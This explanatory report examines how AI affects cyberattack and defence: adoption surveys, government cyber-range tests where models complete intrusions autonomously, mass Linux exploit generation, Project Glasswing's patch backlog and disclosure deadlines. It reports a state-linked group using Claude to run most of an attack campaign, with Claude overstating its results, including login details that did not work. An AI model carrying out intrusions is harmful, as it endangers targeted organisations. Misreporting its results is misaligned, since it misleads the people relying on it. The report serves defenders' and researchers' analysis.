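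Most large organisations are not technology companies, though, and size alone does not guarantee early adoption. In a July 2025 survey by ISC2 (2025), a membership body for security professionals, 37% of respondents at organisations with more than 10,000 employees said their teams had integrated AI security tools, compared with 30% of all respondents.

Many criminals have little reason to adopt AI. Hughes and colleagues explain that most cybercrime relies on ready-made scripts and services, which still work. Success depends more on organisation, marketing and handling customers than on writing code, so a coding assistant does not remove the main obstacle. They found no credible account of a forum user discovering a new vulnerability with a language model. Criminals mainly used AI in businesses that already depended on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

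Adoption has since picked up, and from January 2026 many forum users took up Claude for general programming, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. That is evidence against the idea that criminals are always quicker. Fraudsters on Dread, an underground forum, were also slow to adopt AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides their activity into six stages, and the two in which they carry out a fraud and extract the money contained only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. AI first came up in these two stages 18 and 27 months after the release of ChatGPT.

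Both studies rely on what people are willing to write on forums. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so their results do not cover closed groups or governments. They argue that if AI had greatly improved hacking, somebody would be selling AI hacking tools on the forums. This is a good argument about criminals who sell tools for a living, but an intelligence agency would keep its methods secret. Bengio and colleagues note that, according to AI companies' analyses, groups associated with states already use AI in cyber operations.

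Attackers who rely on ready-made scripts can benefit from AI without using it themselves. If one skilled group uses AI to write a better exploit and sells it, hundreds of buyers can use that exploit. Defenders cannot rely on bought tools to the same extent, because each organisation still has to install and supervise them. AI could therefore have a large effect on victims even if few criminals use it.

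### What surveys have measured

Surveys of defenders give very different answers depending on whom they ask and what counts as adoption. Besides the two surveys already described by Bromiley and ISC2, there are several from 2025 and 2026:

- ISC2 ran a much larger workforce study later in 2025. Channel Insider's *ISC2 Report Shows AI Excitement, Risk Worry, and Burnout* (2025) gives its size, and Current Analysis' *ISC2'S Security Study Finds an Overburdened Workforce Embracing AI* (2025) its results on adoption.
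- SANS also surveyed security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. The figures appear on a software company's page, Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*.
- The security company Flashpoint asked about agents, as Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports.
- Another security company, Swimlane, asked staff how extensively their employers used AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*.

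Digitalisation World's *The rise of AI in cybersecurity* gives the sample size for ISC2's July survey.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, July 2025 (ISC2, Digitalisation World) | 436 security professionals worldwide | The team has integrated AI security tools | 30% |
| ISC2 workforce study, 2025 (Current Analysis, Channel Insider) | Over 16,000 security professionals | Respondents have integrated AI security tools | 28% |
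| SANS AI survey, July 2026 (Bromiley) | 536 professionals whose organisations use AI or plan to | Active use of AI in the security strategy | 78%, up from 50% in 2025 |
| SANS operations centre survey, 2026 (Elastic) | Security operations centres | Use of AI tools | 79%, but 36% in a defined workflow |
| Flashpoint, October 2026 (Palmer) | Security teams | Active deployment of AI agents | 25% |
| Strike48, second half of 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine) | 534 leaders in the UK, Canada and US, at organisations with at least 200 employees and a security operations function | Agents deployed in the operations centre | 74%, up from 36% in May |
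| Swimlane, August to September 2026 (TechCentral.ie) | 500 security workers in the US and UK | AI deployment is "extensive" | 74% of leaders, 49% of practitioners |

Flashpoint and Strike48 both asked about agents in the second half of 2026, but one figure is about three times the other. Part of the gap may come from Strike48's sample, which left out organisations with fewer than 200 employees or no security operations. Companies that sell security products also have a commercial interest in the subject. The Swimlane result suggests another source of error, since managers may overestimate how much their staff use AI. However, Swimlane did not compare managers and staff from the same organisations.

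The SANS figures are better evidence of change because they come from successive editions of one survey. They suggest that AI use grew quickly in a year but often remained limited. Among respondents already using AI, 21% were still experimenting, 33% had deployed it without depending on it, and only 27% called their deployment mature and part of daily operations.

No comparable survey of attackers exists. In the SANS survey, 78% of organisations reported AI-enabled attacks in the past year, and the same share used AI for defence. But 33 of the 78 percentage points were only suspected attacks, and a victim often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. A single gang could also account for many victims. A survey of defenders therefore cannot establish Bromiley's conclusion that attackers adopted AI as fast as defenders and sometimes faster. A fair comparison would have to follow both sides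 from the release of the same model and record when each first used it successfully.

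## How much has AI helped attackers so far?

Nobody surveys attackers, so researchers have to find out indirectly how much AI has helped them. They can test what AI models can do, work out what an attack would cost, or look for harm to real organisations. Strong evidence of one kind can't replace evidence of another, because a model might break into every test network without any criminal using it, and attacks might increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

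### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. An AI agent starts with a connection to the network and a goal, and must carry out the whole intrusion without human help. One range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

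The table combines the May results from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) with the December results from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | What it simulates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
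| The Last Ones | A company network, 32 steps | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

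Ten runs are too few to rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. Two models that both had a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of ten-run comparisons. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the test conditions.

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so at the first attempt (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had deliberately left a route for the agent to find in its earlier ranges but left none in Zero Energy, so the models had to do their own security research.

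The biggest difference between these tests and a real attack is that nobody is actively defending the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's caveats about The Last Ones, which include the lack of active defenders and of any penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI agent responded to incidents. Active defence could matter a great deal, since in the earlier ten-step example a 10% risk of detection at each step stopped about two-thirds of intrusions.

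Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the test was too easy. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore better evidence of what an intruder could do inside a network than of how one would get in.

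In other respects the test may understate the danger. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and says bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve them (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Many real networks may also be less secure than Zero Energy. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, but he does not take the test as evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

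### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. So Mythos Preview was very probably a jump in capability, but the size of the jump is uncertain.

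Two of the newer tests show a large jump in AI's ability to exploit known flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses 41 old flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that component in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did it twice with its own tools. The other test has 898 known flaws, a two-hour limit and some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the assigned flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. Its total rises to 226 if we include runs that reached the goal through a different flaw, which would also serve an attacker.

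Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the academics who created the browser test checked its results.

These tests give the model a known flaw, so they provide little evidence of whether it could have found the flaw itself. Epoch knew of no test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published. This was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of credits for using Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on them. Epoch therefore leaves open how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

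The Decoder reports one comparison that does suggest AI has become better at finding flaws. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But there is stronger evidence that AI has become better at exploiting flaws, and Chauvin expects this ability to help mostly attackers.

### 948 exploits for $1.2 million

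In October 2026, OpenAI used a group of AI agents to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most cloud servers and all Android phones. Within 12 hours they had found 2,308 possible flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these and built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. Using the model cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploit.

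ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had run a similar search in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced 166 exploits for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. By October, the price per exploit had fallen by nearly 60%. The October run used a newer model built for security work, and the two searches may have differed in other ways.

Each of the 948 exploits lets someone who already has limited access to a machine take complete control of it, which is called privilege escalation. As Hackaday explains, the attacker must first get that access, for example through an ordinary user's account or a compromised web application. Kernel flaws that an outsider can use without any login are rare. Choosing a victim, hiding the intrusion from a security team and turning access into money are also left to the attacker.

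The exploits are still valuable because many organisations rely on limited accounts to contain an intruder. OpenAI concluded that a well-resourced attacker with a limited account on an unpatched system should count as having full control of it.

The average price can mislead in both directions. It leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its output. Their work was necessary. In an early run, 20 of the 200 successes the agents claimed turned out to have used a different flaw from the one assigned. But an attacker has no use for 948 exploits that all do the same job, and could stop paying after the first few. For the same reason, multiplying 948 by the $20,000 that the hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid for a single exploit of this kind exaggerates the run's value.

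Attackers may also have had less time to use these flaws than the total suggests. By the end of the ten-day project, 104 of the 948 already had a patch finished or in preparation, and people were publicly discussing another 299. Hackaday attributes these patches and discussions to other Linux contributors. If so, others had independently found about 43% of what OpenAI found, which is not surprising for such a famous program.

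Whole intrusions have also become cheap, at least in simulation. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. If a gang expected to make $100,000 from each success, to use an invented figure, it could spend $168 on each attempt and cover its model costs even if only about one attempt in 600 worked. The gang would have other costs, and the public versions of these models have safeguards against such use. But Haigh expects some open models, whose safeguards no company can enforce, to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

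### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, its name for a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude also overstated its results, and some of the login details it reported obtaining did not work. Anthropic could see what Claude was doing, which outside investigators usually cannot, but it published few details they could check.

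By late 2026, less elite attackers were also using AI agents. Some had adopted frameworks, originally made for legitimate security testing, that connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) says the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which took services down or compromised systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the attackers mostly looked for old, easy openings such as default passwords and badly configured systems. The NCSC thought AI had made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but had not given the attackers abilities that ordinary hackers lack.

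So the attacks that officials describe look quite unlike the tests. The best models can do original research on a hardened network, while criminals have mainly used AI to try more targets. In the earlier formula's terms, AI has so far raised the number of targets $n$ more visibly than the chance of success $p$. According to the same report, the research firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running such frameworks, but this is not a count of attackers because legitimate testers use the same tools.

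AI's role can be unclear even in a prominent attack. In late November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion and took a range of services offline. This was a precaution, and payments continued, according to *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). Two days after the department confirmed the attack, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government had not named the tools or finished its investigation. Without knowing what the attackers used AI for, we cannot tell whether they would have failed without it.

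### A negative time to exploit

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes the best-known figures on how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities in its annual report. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

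This mean covers only the minority of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, so it does not describe the typical vulnerability. Even among exploited ones, a few long-running secret attacks can pull the mean below zero when most attacks start after the patch. For example, if attackers start using nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days.

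Other measures give very different numbers. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from the security company Rapid7 reports that the mean interval fell from 61 days to 28.5 and the median from 8.5 days to 5. Rapid7 measures its median to the day CISA listed the flaw as exploited, not to the first attack. Both companies found that the interval was shrinking, but their figures should not be combined into one series.

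AI is unlikely to explain most of the fall. Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had happened by 2024, before AI models were much good at building exploits. Kutscher says that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

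Criminals have also sped up in ways that don't require AI, such as dividing their work better. One group often breaks in and passes its access to another, and the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's software during the original break-in.

Mandiant's latest data end before Mythos Preview appeared, however. They cannot rule out a large effect in 2026.

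### Two exploited flaws out of 442

Attackers seem to have exploited few of the flaws that Anthropic's models and researchers found. By November 2026, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of them. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the paper, thinks these figures undermine the claim that Mythos began a dangerous new era.

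Two exploited vulnerabilities in 442 is not unusually low, though it does counter the expectation that each AI discovery would lead to an attack. Google's researchers found that one in 431 of all vulnerabilities published in early 2026 was exploited, and at that rate a batch of 442 would contain about one. Google and VulnCheck may count differently, and with numbers this small the difference between one and two isn't meaningful.

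The count is also a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers, because it covers flaws that Anthropic and its partners look for in order to report them, often privately and before a patch exists. If the reporting works, few attackers get to use those flaws. A spy agency that finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret. If it found 50 and secretly used five, VulnCheck's figure would still be two of 442. If a victim later noticed one of those attacks, the flaw would enter the catalogue under the name of whoever reported it, probably with no sign that AI had helped find it.

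Not every rise in recorded attacks is due to AI. Rapid7 confirmed exploitation of seven newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities in 2022, 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. The count more than doubled in the last year, but it had already risen tenfold from 2022, when attackers had little useful AI. Better detection would also raise the count, even if attackers did nothing new.

The number of published vulnerabilities has also grown, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported by ENTER.CO. If attackers kept exploiting the same small share, the number of exploited flaws would also double. Some of the growth in published flaws probably comes from AI, since defenders are using it to find more of them. AI could then increase attacks even if no attacker used it, by giving attackers more published flaws to try.

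## Can software makers fix flaws as fast as AI finds them?

Project Glasswing is probably the largest trial so far of using AI to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and also gave more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview. The partners search software they build or maintain. Anthropic searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and which often depends on volunteers for repairs.

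By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Anthropic wrote then that progress was now limited by the work of checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

### From a finding to a fix

When a model flags a possible flaw in an open-source program, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. They then write a report for the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. A maintainer has to understand the report, design a patch and release it. Many also publish an advisory telling users what the patch repairs.

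One flaw that now has a patch was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit for forging the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so an attacker could have set up a fake bank site that appeared genuine.

Few of the findings were known to have been patched by 22 May. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including 175 that only the model had rated, and had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones. It knew of 75 patches, 65 of which had a public advisory.

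Anthropic says a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, compared with the usual 90-day deadline, but that average may leave out the slow patches. Anthropic does not say which flaws it covers, and 455 of the 530 had no known patch yet. If maintainers fix two flaws out of ten in 14 days each and the other eight are still open after 60 days, an average that covers only finished patches is 14 days.

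### The backlog from May to November

Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard that counts open-source flaws of every severity. In May the dashboard listed 1,596 reports to maintainers and 97 patches. The table compares these figures with the update Anthropic (2026) published 164 days later, on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
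| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

Anthropic sent six or seven new reports for every patch it learned of, and the backlog nearly tripled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

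The two dates are not perfectly comparable. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found in the autumn that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. So maintainers received more than 21 reports a day. Anthropic may also have missed some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

In May, Anthropic could say that maintainers were still early in their 90 days and that many more patches would come soon, but that no longer explains the backlog. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them after more than five months. Some of the rest needed no patch, since Anthropic had by then sent 1,129 reports that nobody had checked, and some were repeats. But the true share patched is lower than 39%, because many of the patches must have been for flaws that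 Anthropic reported later.

Many findings have not yet reached a maintainer. By November, outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws after such a review. Anthropic attributes the gap to limited capacity, though some of the confirmed flaws were also already known. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review.

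### 217 fixes, 629 fixes or 129,000 flaws

The published totals for Glasswing differ greatly because they count different things. The largest is at least 129,000 verified flaws, which Anthropic's partners found between April and July, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

| Number | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | VulnCheck | Entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings |
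| 442 | VulnCheck | Entries in the public CVE catalogue that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic |
| 629 | Anthropic | Open-source flaws that Anthropic reported and knows to be patched |
| 129,000 | CNA | Flaws that some Glasswing partners found and verified, patched or not |

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, criticised the project in November. He compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a rate of about 0.6%, and called the result "a staggering failure". But Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to anyone, so maintainers could hardly have fixed them. A fairer measure of maintainers' progress is 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or about 12%, which is still low. These figures are Anthropic's own.

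It is unclear why the ledger shows 412 fewer fixes than the dashboard. Anthropic hides most details of a ledger entry until its disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the difference. The figure of 217 seems too low, because VulnCheck itself counts 442 catalogue entries and a fix usually exists by the time a flaw enters the catalogue.

Garrity also points to 1,654 findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates, which he takes as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that repeats another of its own findings, so the duplicates are mostly evidence of poor sorting at Anthropic. If an outsider already knew of the flaw, Anthropic withdraws the entry instead, and it had withdrawn 419 entries for this and other reasons.

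He has a stronger case when he questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. The figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, so a smaller share will lead to a new patch.

The count of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But CNA doesn't report how many of these flaws the partners have fixed, so the count is of little use for judging repair.

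### Companies that own their code and volunteers who don't have time

There are signs that companies repair their own software much faster. Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview helped it find in a single version of Firefox. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source reports. Anthropic attributes most of this difference to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. However, the number of companies is unknown, and Anthropic does not say how serious the flaws were or how difficult they were to fix.

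Public records also suggest that large software makers are fixing more flaws. In June 2026, the 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracks published more than 3.5 times as many serious vulnerabilities as in their record month before Mythos Preview. Published vulnerabilities have usually been fixed, but not always.

Volunteers have fared worse. Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches. They were already handling a great many poor AI-written reports from other people.

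Checking was a bottleneck for Anthropic too. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan of their own code and sort the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The November dashboard lists only 3,225 such reports. The drop roughly matches the number of duplicates Anthropic added to its ledger in the autumn, so maintainers had probably received well over a thousand duplicate reports.

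Mythos Preview had earlier found one minor flaw in cURL, a data transfer tool. In November the tool's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said he had received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck discusses, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to judge nine. It therefore judged about four reports for each minor flaw it confirmed.

VulnCheck says this result calls Anthropic's 94.2% into question. The result does show that a project may reject reports that an outside firm would accept, because a bug can be real without being useful to an attacker. But cURL is an unusually hard case. If a model raises roughly the same number of false alarms in programs of the same size, false alarms will make up a larger share of its reports on a program with few flaws left. On a neglected program, Anthropic would probably score better, and the maintainers would have more flaws to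 fix.

Money could help, but most of the support so far is for using AI models. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but they can't pay a volunteer to review it. Besides the credits of up to $100 million for Glasswing, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at launch. In August it committed a further $35 million in credits to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

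### When the secret gets out first

A slow repair does less harm if attackers don't know about the flaw. Coordinated disclosure depends on keeping the flaw secret until the patch is ready, and that secrecy failed twice in the autumn of 2026.

The first case was a set of flaws in PHP that Linux distributors, security companies and other researchers knew about before the public did. On 20 October, a post on the forum Hacker News disclosed the flaws' existence and catalogue numbers. The PHP team then had to warn users before a patch was available. iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) reports that within hours a researcher had posted what he claimed were full details and two demonstration attacks, though iTnews could not confirm that the attacks worked. The EU's cybersecurity service advised organisations unable to patch to consider taking exposed applications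 off the public internet until a fix arrived.

The fix came on 21 October, but accounts differ on whether the leak sped it up. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) puts the leak one day before the planned release. The head of the security company watchTowr, quoted in TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact following major PHP flaw* (2026), said the release had been due on 22 October.

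At least one outsider seems to have known even earlier, because Amazon's decoy server recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, says several security companies saw attempts before the fix. It is unclear whether the 17 October attacker found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone in on the secret.

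The second case came less than a month later. Calif, the company that had found the PHP flaws, had also found one in Java, which runs a great deal of business software. On 17 November it announced that this flaw had leaked too and that it was disclosing it early. Oracle and the open-source Java project issued fixes the same afternoon, according to Hackaday. It is unknown how long the leak had been circulating before the announcement.

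A flaw in very widely used software is hard to keep secret, partly because so many people have to know about it. The maker has to warn distributors so that users can get the patch quickly, and each warning adds to the risk of a leak. In a made-up example where each of 200 people has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of at least one leak is $1-0.995^{200}$, or about 63%.

AI adds the risk that a stranger finds the same flaw without any leak. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the company is seeing flaws rediscovered more often as models improve. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says its programme for rewarding people who report flaws gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Duplicates would also rise if more people were sending in reports, so a given flaw is not necessarily 15 times as likely to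 be found twice. The best evidence is still OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel. By the time the project ended, other people had apparently found about 43% of the same flaws. This evidence all comes from people who report the flaws they find, whereas attackers keep theirs secret and may look in different places.

### Should makers get less time?

In November 2026 two of the most prominent finders of software flaws decided to give makers less time to fix them. One was Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious flaws in widely used software, which had helped make 90 days the usual deadline. Since 2021 it had given makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then waited another 30 days for users to install the patch before publishing details. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* also allowed 14 extra days to a maker who was nearly finished.

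*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that most of these allowances are now gone. Project Zero will publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will move faster, allowing 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest.

Both give rediscovery as a reason. If attackers are likely to find a flaw within three months anyway, keeping it secret for three months protects few users and removes the pressure on the maker to hurry. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

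Software makers consulted by Project Zero raised three objections to a shorter deadline. If the deadline shrank suddenly, Project Zero would publish flaws that the makers had not yet fixed. Makers might also rush to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more dangerous flaws reported by others. And some makers, knowing they could not meet the deadline, might stop trying. Silvanovich says the deadline will shrink in stages because of the first objection.

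Security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears that maintainers will "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys says software makers' concerns are fair, but the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

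A small model helps show what the disagreement depends on. Let $r$ be the chance that attackers find a given flaw for themselves in any 30 days, and suppose the maker would take 60 days to fix it under the old deadline. Attackers then have the flaw before the fix with probability $1-(1-r)^2$. Under a 30-day deadline, the maker either finishes in time, with probability $f$, or sees the unfixed flaw published. The risk becomes $fr+(1-f)$, which is lower than before only if

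$$f>1-r.$$

If attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw each month, more than 95% of makers must meet the new deadline for users to be safer. If the chance is 30%, 70% is enough. The model still favours short deadlines, because it treats publication as no worse than one attacker finding the flaw privately, although publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once.

Large companies that fix their own code might reach 70%. Open-source projects are far below that on Anthropic's figures, since at most 39% of the flaws reported by May had a known patch after more than five months. Those projects had no 30-day deadline, and most of the reports were unchecked, so maintainers may do better with fewer, better reports. Anthropic says it will attach a proposed patch or workaround where it can, and agree on a pace before it sends many findings to one project.

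The new deadlines also have exceptions. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for infrastructure that is hard to update and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The deadlines will not cover findings that no human has reviewed, which made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports on the November dashboard. Anthropic has not always enforced its old deadline either. It has yet to publish some serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days.

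The two policies differ on what to do once a patch is out. Anthropic will still hold back full technical details for 30 days, down from 45. Project Zero has dropped its extra 30 days and will publish when its deadline passes, even if the patch has only just come out. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of safety. If she is right, users have no safe period to install a patch. Anthropic's delay can still help against attackers who cannot yet work out flaws this way, but there should be fewer of them as models improve.

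## Why do fixes reach most organisations late?

When a software maker releases a patch, the organisations that use the software still have to install it. The best-known figures on how long this takes come from Verizon, an American telecoms company. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts the median time to fully fix a vulnerability at 43 days in 2025, up from 32 days a year earlier.

Those figures cover only the flaws on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. Organisations have more reason to fix these quickly than any others, so the median for all flaws may well be longer. The data come from more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

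The median of 43 days probably understates how long organisations take to fix even the listed flaws. They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. If three-quarters of the cases were unfinished, a median over all cases would be longer than the study could measure, so the 43 days probably covers only completed fixes.

### How long the last machines take

A simple example shows what a median of 43 days could mean. Suppose owners patch the same share of the remaining machines every day, so that the number of exposed machines halves every 43 days. The share still exposed after $t$ days is then

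$$S(t)=2^{-t/43}.$$

After a week, about 89% of the machines are still exposed. Owners have patched 90% after about 143 days and 99% after about 286.

Real patching starts faster than in the example and then nearly stops. Qualys, a security company that supplied data to Verizon, tracks each listed flaw on each machine as a separate case. The table compares the example with results from Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, which measures time from the day CISA listed the flaw. Each Qualys year runs from November to October.

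| Days | Still exposed in the example | Still exposed, year to October 2024 | Still exposed, year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 64% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 23% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 5% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

In the latest year, the exposed share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364. Qualys thinks normal procedures will never fix most of the remaining cases. Sometimes nobody knows who is responsible for the machine, or the machine is too important to interrupt.

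Qualys's median for completed fixes is 13 days from listing. Verizon's is longer partly because it seems to count a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has dealt with every affected machine. If an organisation has ten machines and each has an independent 50% chance of getting the patch in any 13 days, the median time until the last one gets it is about 51 days, and an attacker may need only that last machine to get in.

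### More flaws to fix

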